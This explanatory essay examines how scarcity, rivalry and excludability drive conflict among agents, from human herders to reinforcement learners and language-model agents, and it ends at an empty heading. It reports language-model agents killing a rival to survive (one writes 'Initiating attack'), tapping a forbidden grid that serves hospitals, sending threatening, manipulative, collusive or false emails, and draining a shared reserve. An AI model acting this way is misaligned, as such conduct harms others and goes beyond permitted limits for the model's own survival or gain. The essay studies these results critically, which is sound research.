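Economists have disputed Hardin's explanation of the problem. Karpoff (2021) calls it influential but "conceptually flawed" because it blames free choice in a world with limited carrying capacity. The paper contrasts this account with earlier work on property rights, including Gordon's. The arithmetic supports Karpoff on this point. A lone owner chooses just as freely in an equally limited sea and stops at 8 boats. The result changes when others can take what the owner leaves.

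Hardin's later *Tragedy of the Commons* illustrates this with satellite photographs from 1974, which showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in North Africa. The patch was fenced private land with plenty of grass. Its owners grazed one of five sections each year and rested the other four. Outside the fence, where nomads could graze their herds freely, the animals had stripped the ground. This single comparison cannot rule out that the owners had fenced off better land to begin with, or that the fence pushed more herds onto the rest.

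### Adding harvesters one at a time

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) directly varied the number of harvesters in a simulated game called Commons Harvest, played by independent reinforcement learners. The agents collect apples from six patches and earn a reward of 1 for each apple. New apples grow faster when more remain in the patch, but a bare patch never regrows.

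Willis and colleagues trained one agent alone, then added others one at a time until there were seven. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and they repeated this from five random starting points. With two to four agents, all five runs kept the total harvest high. With five to seven, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate every apple and nothing could grow back. The researchers give Hardin's explanation, that the harvester gets the whole apple while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth.

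But adding agents to the same map reduced both each agent's share of the loss from overharvesting and the supply of apples per agent. With seven agents, there were initially a seventh as many apples per agent as with one. Either change, or both, could have caused the collapse.

In a second game, Clean Up, apples grow only if agents spend time cleaning a polluted river. Willis and colleagues scaled the growth of both apples and pollution to the number of players, and the total harvest rose steadily and never collapsed. This doesn't settle the matter, because the main temptation in Clean Up is to leave the cleaning to others, and its apples can return after a decline if someone cleans the river. A proper test would add both players and apple patches to Commons Harvest.

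Willis and colleagues' main aim was to measure how far a game sets individual and group interests against each other. They let agents agree to share their rewards. Each agent keeps a fraction s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1, so its reward becomes

R′ᵢ = s·Rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward. This share ranges from 1, where agents keep everything, down to 1/n, where all n agents receive the same amount and each does best by maximising the total. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate, so a low level means that agents must share much of their reward before they all prefer cooperation.

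To estimate it, the researchers started with agents that had learned without any sharing, then lowered s step by step until the total reward was about as high as it would get. They found the following values:

- **Commons Harvest:** between 0.29 and 0.33. Seven agents collected an average of 295 apples between them at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. At the lower value, an agent's own apple counted two and a half times as much to it as another agent's.
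- **Clean Up:** between 0.25 and 0.29, also with seven agents. In one recorded run, sharing turned an agent into a full-time cleaner that harvested nothing and lived off its share of the others' apples.
- **Externality Mushrooms:** no value, because the game turned out not to be a social dilemma. Five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that reward the group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent gains in the long run from eating the shared kind, even if it cares only about itself.

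These values allow a rough check on the simple arithmetic. Suppose taking an extra apple gives the harvester 1 and costs the group c in later apples, split equally. Under reward sharing, the harvester's net gain is

s(1 − c/n) − (1 − s)(c/n) = s − c/n

An agent therefore gains from restraint when its self-interest level, s, is below c/n, where n is the number of agents. With seven agents and s at about 0.29 to 0.33, c would be between 2.1 and 2.3. Agents that share nothing should then overharvest in any group of three or more, but the learners held back in groups of four.

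The damage from taking an apple probably depends on the number of agents. An apple that one agent leaves is more likely to survive and help the patch regrow in a small group, because in a large group another agent soon eats it. The agents' training history may also matter. The agents in groups of four had first learned to manage the patches alone, while the test of reward sharing began with agents that already stripped the patches. When Willis and colleagues instead began with agents that had only trained alone, cooperation emerged at values of s slightly above the estimated level.

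Willis and colleagues suggest that systems with low self-interest levels may be prone to conflict. Their results show only overuse, not conflict, but overuse can give agents a motive to interfere with each other. They calculate that if all seven agents shared their rewards equally, each would be better off with six standing idle in an empty corner while the seventh harvested alone. Without sharing, an agent that could force the other six into the corner would gain much more. In a DeepMind version of the game, agents could act on that motive by tagging each other out of play.

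### Four language models and a shared reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, kept the number of agents fixed and changed only the supply. Four copies of a language model each managed a household that produced some of its own electricity. Each household needed 10 kWh a night and could cover 7.25 kWh from its daytime surplus, which left it 2.75 kWh short, or 11 kWh a round for all four.

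The agents could draw on a shared reserve that held up to 60 kWh and started half full. Like a fish stock, it grew fastest at half capacity and not at all when empty. It gained rS(1 − S/K) kWh each day, where S is the energy stored, K is the capacity and r is the regeneration rate. Each agent decided how much energy to store privately, contribute to the reserve, request from it, and save by switching off flexible demand.

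The prompt instructed each agent to keep its own household supplied throughout the run. The prompt also stated that energy one household drew was not available to the others, and that draining the reserve would reduce its future capacity for everyone. It included no instruction to cooperate or to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past choices, and they did not know the run would last 24 rounds.

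The researchers set the reserve's maximum daily growth above, equal to or below the 11 kWh shortfall, and ran each condition ten times per model. They measured a "reserve gap", the average fraction by which the reserve ended each round below half its current capacity, counting rounds that ended above that level as zero.

| Greatest daily growth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
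| **13.75 kWh (abundance)** | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **11.00 kWh (equal to need)** | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| **10.00 kWh (scarcity)** | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| **9.17 kWh (greater scarcity)** | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

Under the greatest scarcity, the reserve effectively ran out in 29 of 30 runs. The agents did well at first, but between 93% and 99% of the expensive backup electricity they had to buy came in the second half of the run. The reserve also ran down when the researchers restored fast growth and raised demand to match, so slow regrowth alone did not explain the result.

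The four households could have kept the reserve half full with little restraint. With the reserve growing by 9.17 kWh a round, they needed to save about 1.83 kWh a round in total, or 0.46 kWh each, and each could switch off 3 kWh of demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely self-interested optimisers with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the reserve in every condition. With a factor of 0.90, they would drain it under scarcity, with a gap of 0.582 in the worst case, close to Grok's 0.576. So even when four users share the losses from overuse, they need not drain the reserve if they care enough about the future. The language models behaved as if they cared less about the future, although the experiment can't show whether they were short-sighted, misunderstood the regrowth or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but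 made no clear difference to the other two models.

In all these conditions, every kilowatt-hour that one household drew from the reserve left one fewer for the rest. This rivalry in use was not enough to cause even overuse while supply kept up with need. The study cannot show whether the agents would have acted against each other, because none of their four choices let them block or harm another household. It also covers only one prompt and groups of identical models, and two of the models were small versions of their makers' systems.

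Isolating the effect of rivalry requires varying it while keeping other things the same. *The Role of Rivalry* (Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud, 2006) came close to this in a laboratory experiment with people. It compared a non-rival public good with a rival common-pool resource, using two games with the same best outcome for the group but different Nash equilibria. In both games, participants began fairly close to the group's best outcome and soon moved to that game's equilibrium. So people responded to the difference in rivalry, but removing rivalry did not remove the social dilemma, because each person could still gain by leaving others to contribute to the public good.

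### Can agents fight over something that is not rival?

Agents do fight over some things that don't seem rival in use, such as secrets. Suppose two trading programs could each learn that a company is about to be bought. One program's knowledge takes nothing away from the other's, yet each profits if the other doesn't know, and might cut off the other's news feed to keep it from finding out. They are competing for the supply of cheap shares, because the first to buy will push up the price. If both could buy all they wanted at the old price, neither would need to keep the secret.

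Two people who share a radio can both hear a station without using it up, so the broadcast is not rival, but control of the dial is.

Extra supply cannot make rank less scarce, since two runners can't both finish alone in first place. If each runner wants to beat the other for its own sake, their goals are opposed, like those of chess players. If they want the prize money, the prize is the rival resource, and a second prize would remove the conflict. Competition for rank need not be destructive. In an experiment by Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servatka, rank determined people's access to a shared good. When people could compete for rank through their contributions, the median player contributed everything. When the researchers assigned ranks at random, contributions were lower and declined over time.

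It is easy to find something rival behind any conflict after the fact, so the claim that rivalry is necessary needs a test that could show it to be false. One test is whether a second supply of the disputed thing would end the conflict. More memory would end it for the coding agents, a second radio for the listeners, and more cheap shares for the traders. A second supply would not help two agents who each want to be the only one to have something, but their goals are related.

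By this test, agents with unrelated goals come into conflict only when one agent's use of a resource leaves less for another, or when an agent believes it does. An agent that wrongly thinks a graphics processor can run only one job may kill another agent's process to get the processor.

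## Scarcity: how far demand exceeds supply

Agents have little reason to fight over a rival resource if there is enough of it for everyone. A simple way to express how scarce a resource is, or isn't, is as a ratio:

supply ratio = amount supplied ÷ amount all the agents together could use

At a ratio of 1 or more, every agent can have as much as it can use. Below 1, at least one agent must get less than that, and the lower the ratio, the scarcer the resource. The two coding agents had a ratio of about 1.9 on the large machine and 0.94 on the small one. In the energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the four households needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. The reserve's fastest possible growth gave ratios between 0.83 and 1.25.

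The ratio of demand to supply depends on the period it covers. If we count the imaging task's average memory use rather than its peak, the small machine has about seven times the memory the two agents need, but they still crash if their peaks coincide. The relevant period is how long an agent can wait for more supply. For a fishing crew with a month's food in store, that is a month, but a program that crashes as soon as memory runs out depends on the supply at that instant.

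The ratio also depends on the agents' goals. A modest supply of memory is plenty for the streaming task, but an agent that wants to compute as many digits of π as possible could use any amount of processing power, so every supply is scarce for that agent.

### Low supply, uneven supply and threats to survival

Two agents can face the same ratio of supply to demand in very different circumstances. Suppose each could eat 10 apples a day and would starve on fewer than 3. If 12 apples a day grow across a wide field, the ratio is 0.6, but each agent can eat 6 and neither is in danger. If the same 12 apples grow on a single tree, the ratio is still 0.6, but the agent that gets there first can eat 10 and leave the other to starve on 2. If only 4 apples a day grow, the ratio is 0.2 and survival is at stake wherever they grow, because the two agents need at least 6 to stay alive.

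An agent gains more by fighting over a resource when it needs that resource to survive. An extra apple matters little to an agent that already has 6, but it can save the life of an agent that has 2. An experiment that starves its agents therefore tests the threat of death as well as low supply, and its results may not apply to agents that can survive on less.

### Two learners and a supply of apples

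Gathering, the apple game of Leibo and colleagues, tests low supply without any threat to survival. The two agents were rewarded only for collecting apples. Each collected apple grew back after a set number of steps, so a longer regrowth time made apples scarcer. An agent could also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a set number of steps. The researchers varied the regrowth time and the removal time.

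Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. Let Q(o, a) be the estimate when the agent observes o and takes action a. After it receives a reward r and observes o′, the agent adjusts the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

The maximum runs over the agent's possible next actions, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent expects now and what it expected before. If firing the beam tends to lead to more apples later, the estimate for firing rises and the agent fires more often. The formula does not include the other agent's reward.

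The agents trained for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The researchers measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired divided by the number of steps in which both agents were in play.

Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly and much less so when apples grew back quickly. The differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more. Agents also fired more when a hit removed the other agent for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, an agent had nothing to gain from removing the other, and even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack.

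Scarcity may have encouraged attacks in two ways. It gave agents something to gain from having the apples to themselves, and it left them with spare time. Firing uses up a step that the agent could have spent walking to an apple, which matters when apples are everywhere but hardly matters when the agent is waiting for the next one to grow. The experiment does not separate these effects.

Leibo and colleagues also tested whether Gathering was a sequential social dilemma at each combination of regrowth and removal time. They trained the cooperative policies with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defecting policies with scarce apples and long removals.

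Some combinations were not social dilemmas. Most of the others were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear gave an agent reason to attack. An agent could gain by removing a peaceful rival and taking every apple. It also had reason to fear staying peaceful while its rival attacked, because it would then never have time alone with the apples. When both attacked, they tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone. Scarcity can therefore lead an agent to attack even if it would be content with half the apples.

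### The same scarcity, different learners

Leibo and colleagues also changed the learners and found that the same supply of apples could produce more or less aggression:

- **Discount factor:** Agents that valued future reward more attacked more, probably because the benefit of an attack is delayed.
- **Stored experience:** Agents that learned from a larger store of recent experience (a million steps instead of 100,000) attacked less. The researchers suggest that extra experience helps an agent more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.
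- **Network size:** Agents with larger networks attacked more. Hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than collecting apples, and a larger network can learn harder skills. In Wolfpack, a hunting game in which cooperation is the harder skill, larger networks had the opposite effect.

The result for network size means that simple agents may be peaceful because they lack the skill to attack, even though they have a motive. If small agents don't attack each other in a test under scarcity, the designer can't conclude that larger ones won't.

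The Gathering result is early, and its agents were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default. Researchers still use the game, but often for other purposes. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a version in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and mentions agents that kept stunning each other so neither could earn anything. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), apples always grow back after 25 steps. Neither paper repeats the comparison between scarce and plentiful apples, so they don't confirm or overturn the original finding.

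### Language models about to starve

An agent in Gathering that finds no apples earns nothing but stays in the game. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested language models under much harsher conditions, in which an agent that ran out of energy died. Two copies of a model started next to each other on a grid with no food, each with 20 units of energy. Staying put used 1 unit per step and moving used 2. An agent could share energy with the other, or kill it and take its energy. An agent that stayed put would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other at the start.

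The prompt described these rules but gave the agents no goal, not even survival. The researchers also tried a version with one extra sentence, which told the model that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked or shared:

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| **Gemini-2.5-Pro** | 50% | 0% | 50% |
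| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some agents announced what they were about to do. One wrote: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

The percentages are less precise than they look. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but every figure is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations they give for sharing also fit six trials per model and prompt. If there were six trials, GPT-4o attacked in five of them with one prompt and in one with the other. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time if the prompt made no difference. A model that attacks in 20% of cases would make no attacks in six trials about a quarter of the time, so the zeros do not prove that a model never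 attacks. The paper is also inconsistent about Gemini-2.5-Flash. According to the text, the model attacked only under the "game" prompt, but the table shows the reverse.

GPT-4o stopped attacking when one sentence was added to its prompt. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its attacks came from a genuine survival instinct rather than from playing a game, but the data also fit the explanation that the model is sensitive to how a prompt describes the situation.

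The test also did not vary scarcity, because no trial had any food. In a longer simulation by the same researchers, food grew back and up to 60 agents could share, attack and reproduce. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked there too, although GPT-4o also shared a great deal. The two settings differ in too many ways to show how much of the aggression came from the lack of food.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) varied supply in *Survival at Any Cost?*, but the victims were outsiders rather than rival agents. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, each using 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, which the prompt described as supplying hospitals and homes. In the scarcest condition, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two conditions, each started with enough power to survive without taking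 any.

Nearly half of the 11 models used the forbidden grid substantially more under scarcity. Some models tapped the grid often even when they didn't need to, while others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never did. Agents hardly ever gave each other power. A threat to survival made some models more willing to do harm, but harm also occurred without such a threat, and the threat didn't cause harm in every model.

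### Raising the cost of staying alive

A clearer test would let agents attack each other and change only how scarce the resource is. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, ran such a test with 16 agents, all powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight food sources each produced 3 units a turn, or 24 in all. Every agent had to pay a fixed amount of food each turn, its upkeep, and died if it had none left. Pasichnyk raised the upkeep from 2 to 7 while keeping the food supply the same. The second column below shows what share of the 16 agents' combined upkeep the 24 units could cover:

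| Upkeep per agent | Share of upkeep covered | Attacks | Trades | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 (two runs)** | 75% | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 60 |
| **4** | 38% | 63 | 12 | 60 |
| **5** | 30% | 61 | 29 | 60 |
| **6** | 25% | 39 | 16 | 58 |
| **7** | 21% | 19 | 8 | 20 |

Attacks fell as food became scarcer, mostly because agents died sooner, as Pasichnyk points out. The fall therefore contradicts Gathering less than it seems to. With an upkeep of 2, the agents took 648 actions in one game, and around 12% or 13% were attacks. With an upkeep of 7, they took only 201 actions before the game ended, and about 9% were attacks. The number of attacks fell by three quarters, but living agents were only slightly less likely to attack.

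Food was scarce even in the easiest setting, where it could keep only 12 of the 16 agents alive. The experiment compares severe scarcity with milder scarcity, and no condition had enough food for everyone. With an upkeep of 2, only three or four agents survived to the end, far fewer than the food could have supported. Fighting and poor foraging probably killed more agents in that setting than the shortage did.

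Trades peaked at an upkeep of 5, and Pasichnyk concludes that moderate pressure is best for cooperation. But every upkeep level except the lowest was run only once, so this conclusion rests on a single game. In another game with an upkeep of 2, agents could also reproduce and send messages, and there were no attacks. The two games differed in several other ways, including grid size, but the contrast suggests that agents' other abilities may matter as much as how much food they need.

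Larger simulations with newer models show more about differences between models than about scarcity. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. Agents had to maintain their resources, and could vote on rules or intimidate and punch each other. Some towns developed stable government, while at least one died out. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the Grok town had 180 crimes and died out within four days. There was only one town for each model, so luck may have played a part, but the same environment clearly need not lead to the same amount of conflict.

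Less supply does not hurt every agent. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which language-model agents earn energy by doing jobs. When the researchers cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a round, the larger models dropped out sooner on average, but the three small models lasted through every round. In the version of the game that encouraged cooperation, two agents earned more energy per unit spent than they had with 12 jobs. They used less energy deciding what to do, perhaps because a shorter list made good jobs easier to spot.

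### Scarcity when agents cannot attack

If agents cannot attack, scarcity can only have other effects. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that shared a resource with room for C of them at once, where C ranged from 1 to 6. Each agent used a small language model with 124 million to 410 million parameters. In every round, each agent chose whether to try to use the resource, without knowing C or the number of other agents. If more than C agents tried, the system overloaded.

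Johnson compared five designs. In the simplest, agents decided independently at random. The others added learning, a mixture of different models, or both, and the most elaborate also let agents sense each other and form groups. The best design depended on C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. When C/N was below about 0.5, the simplest design had the fewest overloads. Above that level, the two most elaborate designs had almost no overloads. The ranking also reversed near 0.5 in groups of 11 and 15 agents.

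The flip happens because agents act together. In the most elaborate design, the seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and a lone agent. A group of three overloads a resource with room for two but not one with room for four.

The comparison is less surprising because the simplest design had the capacity built in. Its agents each tried with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, so their average demand always matched the capacity. With room for only one of the seven agents, each would try in a seventh of rounds, and the binomial formula gives an overload in about 26% of rounds. The most elaborate design overloaded in 91.5%. Agents that do not know the capacity can hardly choose the right probability, so the result partly shows the value of building that information in.

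In the overloaded system at C = 1, agents that tended to follow their language model's forecast won 84% of rounds in the most elaborate design. The rules also rewarded agents for holding back when the system was overloaded, so these agents must have won mostly by staying away, without capturing the resource or pushing anyone out of it. Johnson's results therefore concern crowding rather than interference.

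Agents that cannot attack may still be able to deceive each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years in which language models ran competing vending-machine businesses. The agents shared customers, and each aimed for its own profit. A language-model judge, together with checks against the simulator's records, classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained threats, manipulation, attempts at collusion or false factual claims.

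An agent whose stock was in the lowest quarter for its simulation had 1.58 times the odds of sending such an email (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). If 12% of emails were misaligned otherwise, this would raise the figure to about 18%. The result held when Li and colleagues compared each agent with itself at other times, but it weakened when they changed the judge:

| Who classified the emails | Odds ratio for low stock | 95% confidence interval |
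|---|---|---|
| **Main judge (Claude)** | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| **Gemini judge** | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 |
| **GPT judge** | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 |
| **Only emails that all three flagged** | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 |

Only the main judge's interval excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no association. All four estimates fall on the same side of 1, but the association may be small or absent.

Low stock is also an imperfect measure of scarcity. It is defined relative to other stock levels in the same simulation, so some stock counts as low even if every agent has plenty. A business with low stock can also order more, so its low stock doesn't necessarily reflect a shortage in the market. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, but Li and colleagues could not tell whether agents with low stock were lying to get supplies or were too busy to check their facts. Another 21%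 proposed or signalled collusion, in which competitors cooperate at their customers' expense. The study is therefore only weak evidence that scarcity turns agents against each other.

### Herders on rich and poor pastures

Studies of people can cover years of scarcity, which may change what people want as well as what they do to get it. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, compared herders who use common pastures in two parts of southern Namibia. An earlier version, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), gives details of the setting. The richer area produced 400 to 800 kg of plant matter per hectare each season, and the poorer one less than 100 kg. Both areas had about one person per five square kilometres, so the richer one had at least four times as much grazing per person. Its herders also kept more animals, so the difference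 per animal was smaller.

Pairs of herders played an anonymous game called "joy of destruction", in which each could give up some of their own money to destroy some of the other's. They played only once, so they could not use this to punish or deter anyone. About a third of the 120 participants paid to make the other person poorer. Herders in the area with poorer pastures did so twice as often as those in the other area, and this difference remained after the researchers accounted for beliefs, income and inequality.

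Scarcity did not make the herders less cooperative in general. In a second game, herders in both areas contributed similar amounts to a fund that benefited everyone. Those who destroyed money in the first game tended to contribute more in the second. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when there is a large gain to share, but turn spiteful when there is no gain to share and they risk falling behind.

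The researchers also considered whether spiteful people might have ended up on poor land, rather than poor land making people spiteful. Scarcity is a plausible cause because the pastures differ due to the soil, all the participants belonged to the same ethnic group, and people had rarely moved between areas. But the study compares just two areas, so another long-standing difference between them could explain the result.

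Unlike winning a fight over pasture, burning another herder's money in the destruction game does not free up any grass. By the definition used here, agents who pay to harm each other for no gain no longer have unrelated goals, because one now wants the other to lose. Long exposure to scarcity may therefore turn some unrelated goals into opposed ones, as well as giving people a reason to compete. The agents in Gathering could not change in this way because their rewards stayed fixed.

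People sometimes take less from a shared resource when it is scarce. Prediger and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments in which this happened, but also one in which Colombian water users cooperated less after severe shortages. They also cite Edward Miguel's finding that in rural Tanzania, murders of elderly women accused of witchcraft rose significantly after floods and droughts ruined crops. The killers were typically relatives, and a death left a poor household with one fewer person to feed, so a threat to survival can make even family members rivals for food.

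### Does more scarcity always mean more fighting?

Evidence from animals suggests that rivalry can ease when a resource becomes very scarce. In a 1993 review, the biologist James Grant concluded that aggression over resources often peaks when supply is neither very high nor very low. For example, a bird benefits most from guarding a bush with a moderate number of flowers. If the bush has thousands, the bird could feed just as well with others around, and if it has only three, chasing intruders may burn more energy than the nectar provides.

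Leibo and colleagues report more aggression when apples were scarcer. But attacking in Gathering only took up an agent's time and, unlike fighting between animals, could not injure the attacker or use up energy it needed to survive. Pasichnyk's agents could starve, and they attacked less when food was scarcest, but early deaths explain most of that drop. None of the experiments with artificial agents described here clearly shows aggression peaking at intermediate scarcity.

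The peak also depends on fights offering less to win as supply shrinks. In Masumori and Ikegami's test there was no food left to guard, but each agent could still take up to 20 units of energy from the other, which was the only remaining source. A starving agent may also accept a fight that a well-fed one would avoid, because even a little food could keep it alive.

An agent that already has all it can use gains nothing by removing a competitor, but a shortage gives it a motive to do so. This is the best-supported part of the relationship between scarcity and fighting. Once a resource is already scarce, a further cut can increase or reduce fighting, depending on how much is left to win and how much the attacker would lose by attacking.

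## Excludability: whether an agent can shut others out

Excludability is how easily an agent can keep others from using a resource. A shortage gives an agent a motive to get rid of competitors, but driving one away helps little if another can take its place. A fishing crew that chases one boat from the open sea will soon meet another, whereas a farmer who fences off a field can keep the whole harvest.

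Economists combine excludability with rivalry in use to sort goods into four kinds. Samuelson recognised only private goods, which are rival and excludable, and public goods, which are neither. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and the Ostroms later renamed these "toll goods" and added common-pool resources as a fourth kind. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, gives examples of each:

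| | Hard to keep others out | Easy to keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **High rivalry in use** | Common-pool resources: lakes, fisheries, forests, irrigation systems | Private goods: food, clothing, cars |
| **Low rivalry in use** | Public goods: knowledge, national defence, weather forecasts | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs, daycare centres |

Agents with unrelated goals come into conflict over things that are rival in use, so the top row matters most for explaining rivalry. The line between its two cells is not sharp, because the Ostroms let excludability vary from low to high, as they did with rivalry. Excludability also depends on the surroundings as well as on the resource. A computer's free memory is a common-pool resource if any program can claim it, but a private good if an administrator reserves a fixed amount for each program.

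Excludability also depends on whether the resource moves. Ostrom notes that a river and a forest are both common-pool resources but differ in how much their units move. An agent can keep timber by guarding the patch of forest where it stands, but river water flows out of any stretch the agent guards.

### Exclusion by right and exclusion by force

An agent with a recognised right to a resource does not have to guard it. Others may respect the right voluntarily, or a third party such as a court or an operating system may enforce it. Without such a right, an agent has to keep others out itself by threatening them, attacking them or blocking the entrance. Walls make this easier, but they do not determine which agent occupies the space, so an agent that wants it still has to take it and defend it.

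The two kinds of exclusion have opposite effects on the motive to attack. An agent gains nothing by removing a competitor whose share then passes to an heir or back to the owner. But if force decides who holds the resource, an agent gets it by removing the holder.

A network port is the numbered address at which a program receives messages. The operating system gives a port to only one program at a time, but frees it as soon as that program stops. An agent with permission to stop other programs can therefore take the port by force. In tests by Xie and colleagues, agents interfered about three times as often when tasks needed an exclusive name or slot, such as a port, as when the tasks only slowed each other down. Part of that gap arises because an agent can finish a task on a slow processor but not without the port.

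### Twelve learners in a field of apples

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied agents that could exclude each other only by force. Twelve agents collected apples in a shared field, each learning independently with a deep Q-network, as in Gathering. But overharvesting could destroy the supply, as it could in Commons Harvest. The chance that an apple would grow back at an empty spot depended on how many apples remained within two squares of it:

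| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | Never regrows |
| **1 or 2** | 1% | 100 steps |
| **3 or 4** | 5% | 20 steps |
| **5 or more** | 10% | 10 steps |

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, after which all the apples came back.

Agents could also fire a "time-out beam" that removed anyone it hit from the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit did not directly change anyone's reward, and attacking took only a little time away from harvesting.

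A single agent on a smaller map learned to harvest efficiently without destroying the supply. A group of twelve agents went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

During the naïvety phase, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents started by moving at random and picked up apples when they came across them. Apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to its peak. Tagging each other with the beam didn't benefit the agents, and they soon stopped doing it.

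Tragedy began once all the agents had become good at finding apples. Each harvested as fast as it could, which left the apples no time to grow back. At the low point, the field was bare about halfway through each episode. The agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random, and nearly all of them were worse off.

The maturity phase began around episode 1,500. The agents learned that when apples were very scarce, tagging a competitor left more for themselves. As training went on, they tagged each other even when apples were more plentiful. The harvest recovered and rose slightly above its original level.

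During this recovery, the researchers' measure of peace fell while their measure of sustainability rose. Peace was the average number of agents in play, so it would be 12 if nobody fired. Sustainability was the average time step at which agents collected their apples, which is low if they strip the field early and leave none for later.

This happened because tagging reduced the number of harvesters. If each of the twelve agents were hit 16 times in an episode, each would miss 400 of the 1,000 steps, and an average of only 7.2 would be harvesting at any moment. This would help the apples recover, just as removing boats helps an overcrowded fishery. Each agent tagged others to get more apples for itself, not to protect the field, but a side effect was that the apples had time to grow back.

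Perolat and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment without the beam. The agents could no longer fight, and they learned much less sustainable policies, often stripping the field before the episode ended.

Agents tagged each other even when apples were plentiful, but the apples were plentiful only because so many agents were in time-out. All twelve together could still eat more than the field could grow, so apples remained scarce by the supply ratio. The tagging is therefore consistent with the idea that agents fight because of scarcity.

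The group lost little from a time-out because the field had too many harvesters. The time-out also did no lasting harm, since the victim came back uninjured after 25 steps and the beam destroyed no apples. Fights that kill people or burn crops can do far more damage than the overuse they prevent, so it would be a mistake to conclude that fighting is good for a commons.

### One armed agent, and maps with walls

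Tagging removed agents temporarily but did not give any of them a territory of their own. To give one agent a chance to hold territory, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve use the tagging beam. That agent learned to drive the others out of one part of the map. It moved over a smaller area than they did but collected more apples, because it kept the apples in its territory growing while the other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map.

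The armed agent managed its territory well, but conditions were unusually easy because no other agent could shoot back. The researchers wrote that they had to give one agent an advantage to make exclusion possible.

They then armed all twelve agents again and made exclusion easier or harder by changing the walls. Each of the first three maps below had regions enclosed by walls. The researchers followed the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes to see whether it stayed ahead:

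| Map | What happened to the early leader |
|---|---|
| **One entrance to each region** | It had a large advantage, which later faded |
| **One entrance to each region, and one region richer than the others** | It kept its advantage, and the others never caught up |
| **Three entrances to each region** | It had no lasting advantage |
| **No walls** | It had no lasting advantage |

A single agent can cover one entrance with its beam, but not three. On the maps with one entrance, the first agent to learn this could take most of the apples in a region for a long time. Harvests were less equal on the maps where agents could shut each other out. Equality was measured on a scale from 1/12, if one of the twelve agents collected everything, to 1, if all agents harvested the same amount.

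The comparison shows that easy exclusion makes outcomes less equal. It does not establish whether easy exclusion also leads to more fighting, because Perolat and colleagues did not report how often agents tagged each other on each map. An agent that holds a doorway might even tag others less often than agents that keep running into each other in the open, since others may learn to stay away from it.

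### Why everyone tags when some tagging would do

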